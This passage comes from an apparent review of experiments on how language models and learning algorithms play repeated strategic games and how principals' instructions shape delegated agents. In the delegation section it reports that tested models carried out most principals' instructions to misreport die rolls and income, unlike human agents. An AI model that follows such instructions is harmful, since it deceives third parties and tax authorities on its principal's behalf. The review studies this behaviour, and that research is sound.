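The Gemini models cooperated less when matches were expected to be shorter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating in the tournament where matches were likely to end right away. In that tournament, it went from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o Mini had no copies left by the third phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that Gemini adapts to the expected length of a match, and that OpenAI's model cooperated almost always as that length shrank.

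However, GPT-4o Mini's rise to 96 per cent does not necessarily mean it became more generous. Matches in the 75 per cent condition lasted little more than one round on average, so most of its choices were opening moves, and it never defected first. It had only six chances to respond to exploitation and retaliated in five of them. Its mistake was to open with cooperation when few further rounds were likely, and the probability in the prompt did not change that.

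The models wrote a short explanation with every move, and two other language models coded a tenth of the explanations for mentions of the horizon. When the chance of ending was 25 per cent, Gemini cooperated in 63 per cent of the moves whose explanation mentioned the horizon and in 82 per cent of the rest. When the chance was 10 per cent, the rates were almost the same (87 and 85 per cent). This pattern is consistent with the horizon influencing the choice, but a model can also write an explanation to fit a choice it would have made anyway. GPT-4o Mini sometimes cited the 75 per cent chance of ending but still cooperated to build trust for later rounds, which were unlikely to happen.

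The partners mattered here too. A final tournament included three language models, a player that estimates its opponent's strategy and a random player. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 93 per cent of its choices, more than in any other condition. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this to mean that Gemini recognised sophisticated opponents and adjusted. A simpler explanation is that it faced fewer defections. After a round of mutual cooperation, it cooperated again 99 per cent of the time, both in this tournament and in the ordinary one with the same chance of ending.

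Two models appear in both studies, and both cooperated much more when there was no announced last round. GPT-4o Mini cooperated in 88 per cent of its choices in Payne and Alloui-Cros's matches, where each round had a 10 per cent chance of being the last, and in 50 per cent in Affonso's games of cooperation, which had an announced length. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85 per cent of its choices in Payne and Alloui-Cros's matches and 29 per cent in Affonso's games. Most of Affonso's games lasted ten rounds, about the average length of a match with a 10 per cent chance of ending, so a known end could explain part of the gap. But Affonso's figures also include other kinds of games, different prompts and many partners that always defected, any of which could produce a gap this large. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each condition only once, with models that OpenAI and Google have since replaced.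 Giving the same models the same partners, with and without an announced last round, would measure the effect directly.

### Does defection creep forward?

Embrey and colleagues found that people who play a series of ten-round games learn to defect earlier from one game to the next. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, looked for the same process in language models. They put five copies of a model into a group and had every pair play ten rounds, with the exact number stated in the prompt. Then the group played again, and each agent received an anonymous record of its earlier games. They recorded the round in which each agent first defected against each partner, or 11 if it never did. If agents learned backward induction from experience, this number would fall steadily towards 1.

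The models showed no such clean decline. For people, the first defection usually marks the end of cooperation, but the models sometimes defected once early and then resumed cooperating, or switched back and forth. In such cases, the round of the first defection is weak evidence of whether an agent is anticipating the end. All five models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so this result may not hold for the models that companies would entrust with a contract.

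Qwen3-8B's written reasoning led to early defection by a different route. The model assumed that its partner cooperates with some probability p and calculated the average payoff of each move for a single round. Cooperating gives 3p and defecting gives 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, which is always more. It therefore defected in round 3 of a thirty-round game without considering the last round. Because the calculation treats the partner's behaviour as fixed, it ignores how defecting now affects what the partner does next. This leads to the same early moves as backward induction but for a worse reason, because it would recommend defection even in a game without an end.

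Since this error concerns the future in general, a reminder might correct it. Jung and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt saying that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total over the game. They had Qwen3-8B play against programmed opponents that were either generous or extortionate, meaning that they cooperated just enough to keep the other player cooperating on unequal terms. Without the sentence, Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 percentage points more often with the generous opponents than with the extortionate ones. With it, the difference was 80 points. In the groups of five, the sentence also made Qwen3-8B cooperate more and defect later. It had no such effect on Llama-3.1-8B, which cooperated more with extortionate opponents than with generous ones either way. (Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model from the same developer, has a similar inverted response in Affonso's data.)

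Partners that keep cooperating through the final rounds can encourage some models to cooperate and give others someone to exploit. Jung and colleagues instructed two of five agents to cooperate in this way and compared the other three with agents in a group without such partners. With Qwen3-8B, the uninstructed agents cooperated 14 percentage points more and first defected 1.3 rounds later. With Gemma-3-12B, they cooperated 9 points less and first defected almost three rounds earlier.

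Groups that know when the game will end do move somewhat towards defection. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), three agents played a public goods game that they knew would last ten rounds. In each round, an agent could keep 10 points or contribute them to a pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.1, 2 or 2.9 and divided equally among the three. Contributing reduced an agent's own payoff by 6.33 points with the lowest multiplier and only 0.33 with the highest, so a purely selfish agent would never contribute.

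Huynh and colleagues report that the agents converged on defection towards the end of the game. One would expect this late decline, rather than a collapse from round 1, if players notice the end only when it is near. But every game had the same announced length, so the trend may also come from agents that stopped contributing because others had. With three players, an agent cannot punish a free-rider without also hurting the player who contributed, so one defection can end cooperation among all three.

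### Algorithms that learn by trial and error

A language model starts a game with whatever it has learned from text. Firms also use algorithms that know nothing about a game at first and learn from the payoffs they receive. *Q-learning* is a simple method of this kind. The algorithm keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run value of each move in each situation, and here a situation is what both players did in the previous round. After each round, it corrects one entry in the table:

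new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff just received + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate α determines how much the latest experience counts, and δ determines how much the future counts. The algorithm usually makes the move with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random move, which it does less often over time.

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of learning algorithms with people in twelve versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player earned 50 for defecting against a cooperator, 25 when both defected, 12 for cooperating against a defector, and 32, 40 or 48 when both cooperated, depending on the version. For the people, δ was the chance that another round would follow, so they never knew which round would be the last. The human data came from earlier experiments and from 240 new participants.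 The algorithms trained against the same partner for up to a billion rounds, and the researchers then measured cooperation over another 1,000.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people cooperated than the algorithms did. In each cell, the first figure is for the standard algorithms and the second is for algorithms that tried far more random moves during training.

| Chance of another round (δ) | Reward 32 | Reward 40 | Reward 48 |
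|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 / 8 | 21 / 21 | 42 / 45 |
| 75% | 19 / 19 | 59 / 60 | 37 / 41 |
| 90% | 27 / 36 | 41 / 60 | 23 / 7 |
| 95% | 14 / 44 | 27 / −2 | 28 / −4 |

People cooperated more than the standard algorithms in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The largest gap was at a reward of 40 and a 75 per cent chance of another round, where people cooperated about 60 per cent of the time and the algorithms almost never did. Only the more exploratory algorithms cooperated more than people, and only when both the reward and the chance of another round were high.

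Kasberger and colleagues conclude that algorithms cooperate less than people, especially where cooperation is risky. One measure of this risk is the threshold that Embrey and colleagues used for people, which is how likely a partner must be to cooperate before cooperating is the better choice. With a reward of 32 and a 75 per cent chance of another round, the threshold is 81 per cent, so it is unsurprising that the algorithms defected. But it is only 27 per cent in the version of the game where the standard algorithms fell furthest below people. With a reward of 40 and a 90 per cent chance of another round, it is 9 per cent, yet the exploratory algorithms' cooperation rate was still 60 percentage points lower than people's. Risk therefore explains only part of the gap, and the way the algorithms learn must matter as well.

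People mostly cooperated by using tit-for-tat or grim trigger, while algorithms that trained with a single partner used tit-for-tat but hardly ever grim trigger. Some of these algorithms learned to cooperate only after a round in which both players had defected. Two players who follow this rule alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate half the time. When the researchers trained the algorithms in larger groups with changing partners, this rule disappeared and grim trigger became common. How such an agent retaliates therefore depends partly on the partners it trained with.

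The game had no fixed end, so none of this defection comes from reasoning about a last round. Even with a fixed end, these algorithms could not have learned endgame defection, because their table records what happened in the last one to three rounds but not how many rounds remain. They would treat round 10 the same as any earlier round with the same recent history. An agent of this kind would play the last instalment of a chair order like one in the middle, unless its developers added the number of remaining instalments to the table and retrained it.

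## Do AI agents reason backwards and model the other player?

A language model whose prompt states the length of a game has information that the Q-learning algorithms lacked. Its moves seldom show whether it uses this information, because it can take at step 1 from memory or pass after careful reasoning. Researchers have therefore changed the announced end of the game, the payoffs or the description of the opponent, and checked whether the model's moves change as reasoning would require.

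### Counting steps of reasoning

The guessing game that Barak and Costa-Gomes gave their students, in which the number closest to two thirds of the average wins, measures how many steps ahead a player thinks. A level-0 player, who ignores the others, chooses 50 on average, and levels 1, 2 and 3 choose about 33, 22 and 15. In general, a level-k player's choice a(k) is the best response to the choice of a player one level below:

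a(k) = BR(a(k − 1))

Backward induction is also a chain of best responses, but it starts from the last move of the game, while level-k reasoning starts from a guess about a naive player. The table below applies level-k reasoning to the running example, assuming that a level-0 player tosses a coin at every step.

| Level | As A, takes at | As B, takes at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 5 | step 4 |
| 2 | step 3 | step 4 |
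| 3 | step 3 | step 2 |
| 4 | step 1 | step 2 |

A level-1 player A passes at step 3 because an equal chance of 150 or 40 averages 95, slightly more than the 90 on offer. From level 2 on, each player chooses to take one step before it expects its opponent to take. A needs four levels to reach the backward-induction move, but the plans that earned A the most against people were those of levels 2 and 3 in the zero-end version and level 1 in the fair-end version.

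Player A takes at step 3 whether reasoning at level 2 or level 3, so an observer cannot tell the two levels apart. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) point out that many games used to test models have this problem, and that models may have read the published solutions. They built four games in which every level up to nine has its own best choice. In one, five players sit in a ring and earn bonuses for naming a number exactly three below one neighbour's or exactly seven above the other's. Successive levels choose 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, so a model cannot succeed by subtracting three each time.

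Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, played these games against opponents with reasoning depths from 0 to 9. When the prompt described the opponent's depth, the models usually found the right choice. Their errors came from reasoning the wrong number of steps, and they rarely miscalculated a best response. When they instead had to infer the depth from 30 of the opponent's earlier choices, which included some noise, their accuracy fell sharply, by amounts that differed between games.

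So these models can follow a long chain of "I think that you think" if someone tells them where it starts. But a delegated agent has to work out for itself, from a few moves, how deeply the other side's agent reasons, and the models did this badly.

### Reacting to the end without reasoning from it

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested whether models reason backwards from a known last round. Six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, played the same kind of public goods game as the participants in Bonn. They played in groups of four with 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed gave every member 0.4 tokens. The models were told either that the game would last ten rounds or that each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another.

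A selfish player who reasons backwards contributes nothing in the ten-round game. In the open-ended game, contributing can earn that player more. If all four players contribute everything until someone stops, each earns 32 tokens a round, or 160 in an average game of five rounds. A player who keeps everything from the start earns 44 in the first round and 20 in each later round, or 124 over five rounds.

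Alibaba's instruction-trained 32B model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more in the open-ended game, depending on how much randomness Teo allowed in its output. The smaller models and the versions without this training did not contribute differently in the two games. But when the prompt added "This is the final round", the 32B model still contributed its usual amount at all but one randomness setting. Contributions also rose slightly over the ten rounds on average, while human contributions in Teo's comparison data fell by 0.91 tokens a round.

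Teo concludes that the model recognises a type of game and retrieves a level of cooperation that goes with it, without working out what the current round implies. In the guessing game, too, the 32B model gave the same answer, 44.44, at every setting. This is two thirds of two thirds of 100, and it doesn't match any level of reasoning that starts from 50.

The evidence for retrieval is weaker than this suggests, because a conditional cooperator would play in much the same way. Such a player would contribute less in a game with a known end, where it expects less from the others, but would still contribute in the last round if they had done so until then. Teo's 32B model looks like a conditional cooperator. Its contribution rose by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token the others gave, close to the range for human conditional cooperators. The lack of a last-round drop is therefore evidence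 against selfish backward induction, but is compatible with some other kinds of reasoning. Teo's sample prompt also announces ten rounds, lists the results of two and then calls the next one the final round. If the prompts in the experiment did the same, the model may have had good reason to ignore the statement that the round was final.

These results may not carry over to larger models. Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro defected in every final round, and Teo suggests that backward induction may appear only in models larger than those in this experiment. But the two studies also differed in their prompts, since Teo had models answer with only a number, while Affonso let them write out their thoughts first. Working back through ten rounds takes a chain of intermediate conclusions, which a model cannot write down if it must answer at once. Teo also tested only one family of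 models.

### Cooperation that does not follow the stakes

A drop in the last round does not prove backward reasoning either. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models in a game in which six players each start with 40 units and put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, there is a probability p, stated in the prompt, that the players lose everything they have kept. The fair share is 2 units a round, which leaves each player with 20. A group that contributes nothing keeps 40 × (1 − p) per player on average, so reaching the target is worthwhile only if p is above one half.

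Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, and its groups reached the target in only 2 per cent of games. It skipped the last payment as often when the pool needed the money as when the others' fair shares were enough to reach the target. At a 90 per cent risk of loss, if the other five pay, a player who pays the last 2 units keeps the remaining 20, while one who doesn't ends up with 2.2 on average. The model seems to have responded to the round number rather than to the consequences of stopping.

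Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna paid about 20 units each in groups made up of copies of the same model, whether the risk was 10 or 100 per cent. Grok 4.20 paid far more than its share. Four of the five models also paid between 18 and 37 units each when the risk was zero. Paying at zero risk costs the player money and helps nobody, so neither caution nor generosity can explain it.

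To test whether the models respond to others, the researchers also had each one play with five programmed partners. If the partners never paid, the target was out of reach, and if they always paid 4, they reached it without the model's help. The best response in both cases is to pay nothing, but no model consistently did so. The models played optimally in 186 of 1,000 games with programmed partners, and in all 186 the best plan was to pay the fair share, which they tended to do anyway.

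The paper's title slightly overstates the result. In games with partners who paid fixed amounts, the type of partner explained at least 69 per cent of the variation in payments for every model except Grok 4.20. Once the outcome was certain, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost stopped paying, while Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 wasted another 8 to 16 units per game. The models therefore reacted to their partners, but hardly at all to the size of the risk.

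### People, other AIs and "AI models like you"

In the centipede game, an agent's first move depends on what it expects of the other player, so it matters whether models distinguish between kinds of opponent. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) gave the guessing game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The prompt described the opponents as humans, as other AI models or as "AI models like you", and each model answered 50 times per version. These are some of the median guesses.

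| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against "AI models like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kim classified 21 of the models as distinguishing between human and AI opponents, and 12 of these typically guessed zero against any AI. A guess of about 20 against humans is sensible, because people averaged 36.7 in an early experiment that Teo uses as a benchmark, and two thirds of that is about 24. The models' guesses may reflect accounts of such experiments in their training data, since the game and its human results are famous.

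Kim calls this ability self-awareness and reports that such models rank themselves above other AIs and other AIs above people. The models' guesses differ greatly between human and AI opponents, but the evidence that they view themselves as distinct from other AIs is weak. Adding the words "like you" lowered the guesses of the 21 models by a further 1.15 points on average, and for most of them the median did not change. A model that has learned to associate "AI" with perfect play would produce nearly the whole pattern without any representation of itself.

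If agents carried these beliefs into the running example, the same agent might wait until step 3 against a person but take at step 1 against another AI. If two such agents played each other, their principals would get 40 points in total. Kim's experiment had no sequential games, so this remains a prediction.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested how an opponent's identity affects cooperation. In each of 20 rounds, two players received 10 points each and could put any number of them into a pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3-235B. They told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or, falsely, itself, identified by name. The models were also instructed to put collective welfare first, instructed to maximise their own payoff, or given neither instruction.

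In the first study, changing the opponent's name moved contributions by up to 4 points out of 10, in a direction that depended on the instructions. When both players had the collective instruction, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less if told it was playing a copy of itself. When both had the selfish one, it contributed 3.0 points more. In the second study, the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the opponent's name every round and no longer asked for reasons. All but two of the 36 differences were then under one point, and many changed sign. The models react to being told that they face themselves, but this experiment does not show a stable belief behind the reaction.

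### Why copies are not separate players

Game theory tests a pair of strategies by changing one player's and holding the other's fixed. This test makes little sense if both agents run on the same model with the same instructions, because whatever leads one to keep its points will usually lead the other to do the same.

In Long and Teplica's game, a player who contributes a point gets 0.8 back and so loses 0.2, whatever the other player does. But if the other player is a perfect copy and also contributes a point, each gets back 1.6 and gains 0.6. With an imperfect copy, contributing is worthwhile if the copy gives at least a quarter of a point more for every point the player gives. A game theorist can object that the player's choice doesn't cause the copy's, so keeping the points still earns more. Fourny and colleagues reject this assumption of independence. Whichever side is right about what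 a rational player should do, the correlation between the two agents lets an outsider predict that they will succeed or fail together.

In Long and Teplica's third study, four real copies of a model played together. With the collective instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 gave up to 2.5 points more when it knew that the others were copies, but with the selfish instruction there was no significant difference. An agent that reasoned from the correlation between its own choice and its copies' choices would have given more under both instructions. When the researchers asked for reasons in the first study, the models seldom mentioned playing against themselves, and Long and Teplica do not claim that any of them reasoned this way.

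Deployed copies would also be less alike than copies in an experiment. The retailer's agent and the manufacturer's agent have different roles, goals and instructions even if one company built both, and randomness in their output makes them differ more.

### Do moves follow from beliefs?

In Aumann's proof, a player is rational if its move is the best one given what it knows. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) directly tested whether models meet this definition, using three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters that played small poker, dice and board games with hidden information. At every decision, the researchers asked the model for its move and, in a separate prompt, for the probabilities it assigned to what it could not see, such as the opponent's card. They could then compute the best move given those stated probabilities.

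In their stated beliefs, the models put 25 to 29 per cent of the probability in the wrong place, compared with what a perfect reasoner would infer about an opponent playing the equilibrium. A player who never updated the initial odds would have misplaced only about 20 per cent. The models' moves matched the best response to their own stated beliefs 39 to 53 per cent of the time, compared with 36 to 38 per cent for random moves. In the games where a model's moves responded to the situation at all, Qwen beat chance by 19 points and Mistral by 17, while OLMo was 4 points below it.

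Kingston and colleagues also started some games with scripted moves that led to positions equilibrium play almost never reaches, much like step 2 after an unexpected pass. Across nine combinations of model and game, the models' play from these positions was closer to the theoretical solution than a random player's in three, further from it in three, and not clearly different in three. A small model's play after a surprise is therefore hard to predict, even in games with a definite theoretical solution.

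A mismatch between a stated belief and a move does not prove that the model had no belief. Kingston and colleagues make no claim about internal beliefs, and their two prompts described the opponent differently. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple statistical models, called probes, to read hidden facts about the game from the internal activity of three open language models of 20 to 70 billion parameters. In four out of five tests, the probes recovered the facts more accurately than the language models reported them when asked. But the language models used this information poorly. Acting optimally on what the probes found would have raised the payoff in about 95 per cent of games.

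Zhang and Sarkar, by contrast, found that reasoning and moves agreed closely. They tested newer models, which wrote the reasoning and the move in one response, so the reasoning could influence the move. Huynh and colleagues asked for the two separately and again found a gap. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy had the higher payoff at each level of risk, but contributed the same amount regardless.

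Close agreement between an agent's stated reasoning and its move doesn't prove that the reasoning produced the move, as with the explanations in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments. If the retailer's agent breaks off the deal after the first batch of chairs and explains that it expected the manufacturer to default, the explanation is plausible but doesn't establish why the agent broke off. A better test is to change the evidence about the manufacturer and see whether the agent still breaks off.

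### The assumptions, one by one

The prediction that A takes at step 1 rests on seven assumptions about the players. The evidence on AI players is as follows.

1. The payoffs are fixed, and the players know them. This is supported for most of the larger models when the prompt lists every payoff, but three of the eight models in the centipede experiment could not read them reliably. It is untested for payoffs that a principal has described loosely.

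2. The player maximises its own payoffs. As a general claim, this is contradicted, most clearly by the models that paid to prevent a loss that could not happen. It comes closer to being true when the prompt states the goal. When Huynh and colleagues told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only its own final payoff mattered, its contribution at zero risk fell from 18 units to 0.3. At a 10 per cent risk, it still paid about 20.

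3. The player reasons to the end of the game. This is contradicted for small models that answer at once and unsettled for larger ones. Many of the larger models defect in the last round, but none of the experiments so far has caught one defecting a round earlier because the last round is already lost. Longer games are probably harder. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, found that models' performance in formally specified games declined as the number of steps grew. A long prompt is not the main obstacle, according to *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026). Models trained on small games solved 83 per cent of three-by-three games padded to the length of twelve-by-twelve ones, but only 7 per cent of real twelve-by-twelve games.

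4. The player remembers earlier moves. This is supported in the narrow sense that the prompt usually contains the history. Unbiased use of that history is contradicted, since Sobotka and colleagues found that the models' internal beliefs leaned on the first and the most recent moves. When Kingston and colleagues added a summary and a transcript of earlier hands, the models varied their moves more in most of the games where this was measurable, but their stated beliefs became less accurate. They did not check whether any longer prompt would have had the same effect on the moves.

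5. The player is one player, and not one of many copies. This is contradicted whenever the same model plays both sides with the same instructions, which is how many experiments run. For copies that act for different principals, it is untested here.

6. The player knows the horizon. This is supported where the prompt states it, because Teo's largest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and many of Affonso's models all changed their play in response. Other models ignored the same information. In a trade without an agreed last instalment, there is no horizon to know.

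7. All of this is common knowledge. This is untested. Researchers have asked models what they expect of an opponent, but not what they think the opponent expects of them, and step 1 of the running example needs five such layers. Zhang and Sarkar's models could compute that many when a description supplied them. Kim's results suggest that agents would not supply them to each other. GPT-5 guesses zero against other AIs, as though it were certain that they reason to the end, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 guesses 9, so it is not.

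## How do a principal's instructions change what the agent does?

In nearly all experiments on language models so far, the model played for itself. A delegated agent plays for a principal, who may spell out its moves, give it only a goal, or choose it for how it already behaves. The principal's result depends on whether the agent does what the principal wants and on what the other side's agent does.

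### Faithful agents and good results

Sourbut and colleagues split the problems of control and cooperation into four measures, each running from 0 to 1. *Individual alignment* measures how similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's. *Individual capability* measures where the agent's payoff falls between the worst and the best it could get against the other player's move. *Collective alignment* measures how similar the agents' preferences are. *Collective capability* measures how far agents that make no mistakes get from the worst equilibrium towards the best total payoff, whether through contracts, communication or any other means.

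Suppose the retailer and the manufacturer exchange one payment for one batch of chairs at the same time, and their payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Manufacturer's agent delivers | Manufacturer's agent holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer's agent pays | 3 each | retailer 0, manufacturer 5 |
| Retailer's agent holds back | retailer 5, manufacturer 0 | 1 each |

If each agent is perfectly capable and wants exactly what its firm wants, both hold back and each firm gets 1. If both agents instead want the largest total for the two firms together, each goes through with the exchange whatever the other does, because the total is 6 if both go through with it, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Each firm then gets 3.

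To measure alignment in their experiments, Sourbut and colleagues shift each player's payoffs to average zero and scale them to the same length, so that only the pattern of preferences counts. Individual alignment is then 1 minus half the distance between the agent's payoffs and the principal's. In the example, the alignment between a firm and an agent that wants the largest total is only about 0.45. The alignment between the two agents is 0.08 when both are faithful to their firms and 1 when both want the largest total. Both firms do better with the second pair, even though those agents share their preferences less. But a firm that switched to such an agent alone would get 0, so neither has a reason to go first.

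This is consistent with the theory, which gives an upper limit on the principals' losses. Perfect individual alignment and perfect capability of both kinds guarantee an outcome in which no principal can do better without another doing worse. With low alignment, a good result is still possible but no longer guaranteed.

Sourbut and colleagues also tried to estimate the four measures from limited observations. In 100 randomly generated games of each size, their estimates of alignment were far more accurate than their estimates of capability. To estimate alignment, an observer can compare the agent's and the principal's payoffs in whatever outcomes occur. To estimate capability, the observer must also know what the agent could have achieved otherwise, and has to see the agents act both alone and together. But this assumes that the observer knows the agent's own payoffs, and a language model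 has no list of them. Its preferences have to be inferred from its moves, which also depend on its capability, so alignment is probably harder to measure in real agents than in these simulations.

### Programming a delegate in advance

Several experiments suggest that people cooperate more when they program a machine to play for them. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch reported this for a social dilemma in 2019. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) summarise the result in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, writing that programming a machine led people to consider the long-term consequences of their choices. In another study by de Melo, people behaved more fairly when they acted through a machine, but they were just as fair when they only had to state in advance what they would do in every situation. The effect may therefore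 come from deciding in advance rather than from the machine.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues used the same game in which Claude Haiku 4.5 and four other commercial models paid into a common pool. Each of the six players had 40 units, and a group that fell short of the target of 120 had a 90 per cent chance of losing everything it had kept. Some participants picked one of five ready-made agents, in the experiment from the first section. Others programmed their own by choosing a first payment, a threshold for what the rest of the group had paid in the previous round, and the payments to make above, at and below that threshold.

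When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target, compared with 13 of 15 groups using ready-made agents and 7 of 8 using programmed agents. The difference is in the expected direction but is weak evidence, because a gap at least this large between the groups with and without agents would arise by chance about one time in five. The groups without agents also came from an earlier experiment. Payoffs were more unequal when agents played.

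About 31 per cent of the agents that people programmed paid 2 units in every round. Another 41 per cent compensated, paying more when the others paid less, and only 10 per cent reciprocated, paying more when the others did. Compensation makes sense when the whole group needs to reach a target. In the chair trade, a compensating agent would send a larger payment to a manufacturer that had just sent a smaller batch, and a selfish manufacturer could exploit this until the money ran out.

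Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, ran a larger experiment with 460 people in groups of four. The target was 80 units and the risk of losing everything was 50 per cent. Some groups played for themselves and others programmed agents. The possible payments in each round were either 0, 2 and 4 or 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. After the first game, participants learned that they would play a second with the same group, and those with agents could reprogram them.

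With three possible amounts, groups with agents paid significantly more than groups without them in both games, but did not reach the target significantly more often. With five possible amounts, 91 per cent of the groups that played for themselves reached the target, compared with only about half of those with agents. The agents paid enough on average, but some groups paid too much and others too little. In the first game with three amounts, the average pool was 92 units, 12 more than necessary. In the second, it was almost exactly 80, but many groups still fell short.

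Players who pay their fair share keep only 10 units on average if their group falls just short of the target. They keep 20 if everyone pays their fair share and the group reaches it, which is also the average if nobody pays anything. People who play for themselves can see in round 9 that the pool needs four more units and add them, but an agent could follow only the rule its principal had written in advance. Terrucha and colleagues did let participants program a switch to a second strategy once the pool reached a certain size, but that is a crude substitute for adjusting during play.

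After a failed first game, groups that had played for themselves tended to pay less than groups that had succeeded, but people with agents raised their payments, even though they had experienced more inequality. Terrucha and colleagues consider whether people see an agent's low payment as a mistake and so feel less betrayed.

### Why deciding in advance may help

*Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, an earlier version of the 2022 paper, gives two reasons why agents could make groups more cooperative. People who act through an agent fear betrayal less, and because they cannot change the agent during the game, they must consider the final result before they start. The published version adds that an agent removes the temptation to abandon a plan halfway, which makes delegation a form of commitment.

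These reasons apply best where cooperation is in each player's interest as long as the others cooperate. In the game with a 90 per cent risk, a player who pays a fair share in a successful group keeps 20 units, while members of a group in which nobody pays keep 4 on average. Players in that game mostly need to avoid abandoning cooperation out of fear. In the centipede game, by contrast, a player who plans ahead faces the same argument for taking as one who decides at each step. Hu and colleagues compared the two ways of choosing in six centipede games and found a significant difference in only one. Fernández Domingos and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which agents that people designed for trading and negotiation came closer to the selfish solution of game theory than people do when they bargain directly.

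### When the principal gives only a goal

All these agents followed explicit rules, so their principals had to decide what they wanted. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when principals don't have to decide. Its 13 experiments studied cheating for money, mostly with a die-roll task. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned 1 to 6 cents per roll, depending on the number they reported, so they could earn more by lying.

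In the first two studies, some participants reported the rolls themselves and others had a machine do it. They instructed the machine in one of three ways: by writing down which number to report for each roll, by choosing one of three sets of example reports to train it on, or by turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The two studies had almost the same results.

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
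|---|---|
| In person | about 95% |
| Machine with an explicit rule | about 75% |
| Machine trained on chosen examples | about 50% |
| Machine with a goal set on a dial | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain this by arguing that cheating feels less wrong to people when they can get a dishonest result without asking for it. People can turn a dial towards profit without facing the fact that they are cheating, which they can't do when they have to write "if I roll a 1, report a 6".

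The last row may exaggerate the effect. The dial had seven settings. If only the one at the honest end counted as honest, a participant who turned the dial at random would count as honest one time in seven, about the rate in the table. Köbis and colleagues report that their main findings also hold when they use the reported rolls instead of the three categories of honest, partly dishonest and fully dishonest, so the difference between interfaces is probably real. But the 15 per cent does not mean that 85 per cent of people set out to cheat.

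In a third study, which used die rolls, 390 principals wrote plain-language instructions for both a person and a language model. They did not ask the model to cheat significantly more often than they asked the person. In this study and a similar one about declaring income for tax, people carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, although they earned more by obeying. The models carried out about 95 per cent in the die-roll study and 60 per cent in the tax study. The four models, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the principal's instructions, reduced their compliance more than a general reminder that dishonesty is wrong.

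A person acting as an agent sometimes protects third parties from the principal, but these models mostly did not. This matters for trade, because a human employee might refuse if a manufacturer's principal wrote "take the deposit and don't ship".

Delegation seems to make people more cooperative in one kind of experiment and more dishonest in another, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* lists its overall effect on cooperation and honesty as an open question. In both kinds of experiment, people used the agent to get what was good for them, and delegation made this easier when the principal did not have to spell out anything unpleasant. In the common-pool game, an agent that pays its share also helps its own principal. In the die game, honest reports cost the principal money, and lies harm no other player. When Köbis and colleagues let principals choose between agents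 based on past reports, they preferred dishonest ones.

A vague goal has a different weakness in the centipede game. "Get us as many points as you can" does not specify when the agent should take. Against the people who played the running example, the best plan for player A was to take at step 3 in the zero-end version and step 5 in the fair-end version. An agent that reads the goal as a request for the textbook solution takes at step 1 and gets 30 points, although its principal did not ask for early defection or a poor result.

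### Who gains when agents cooperate?

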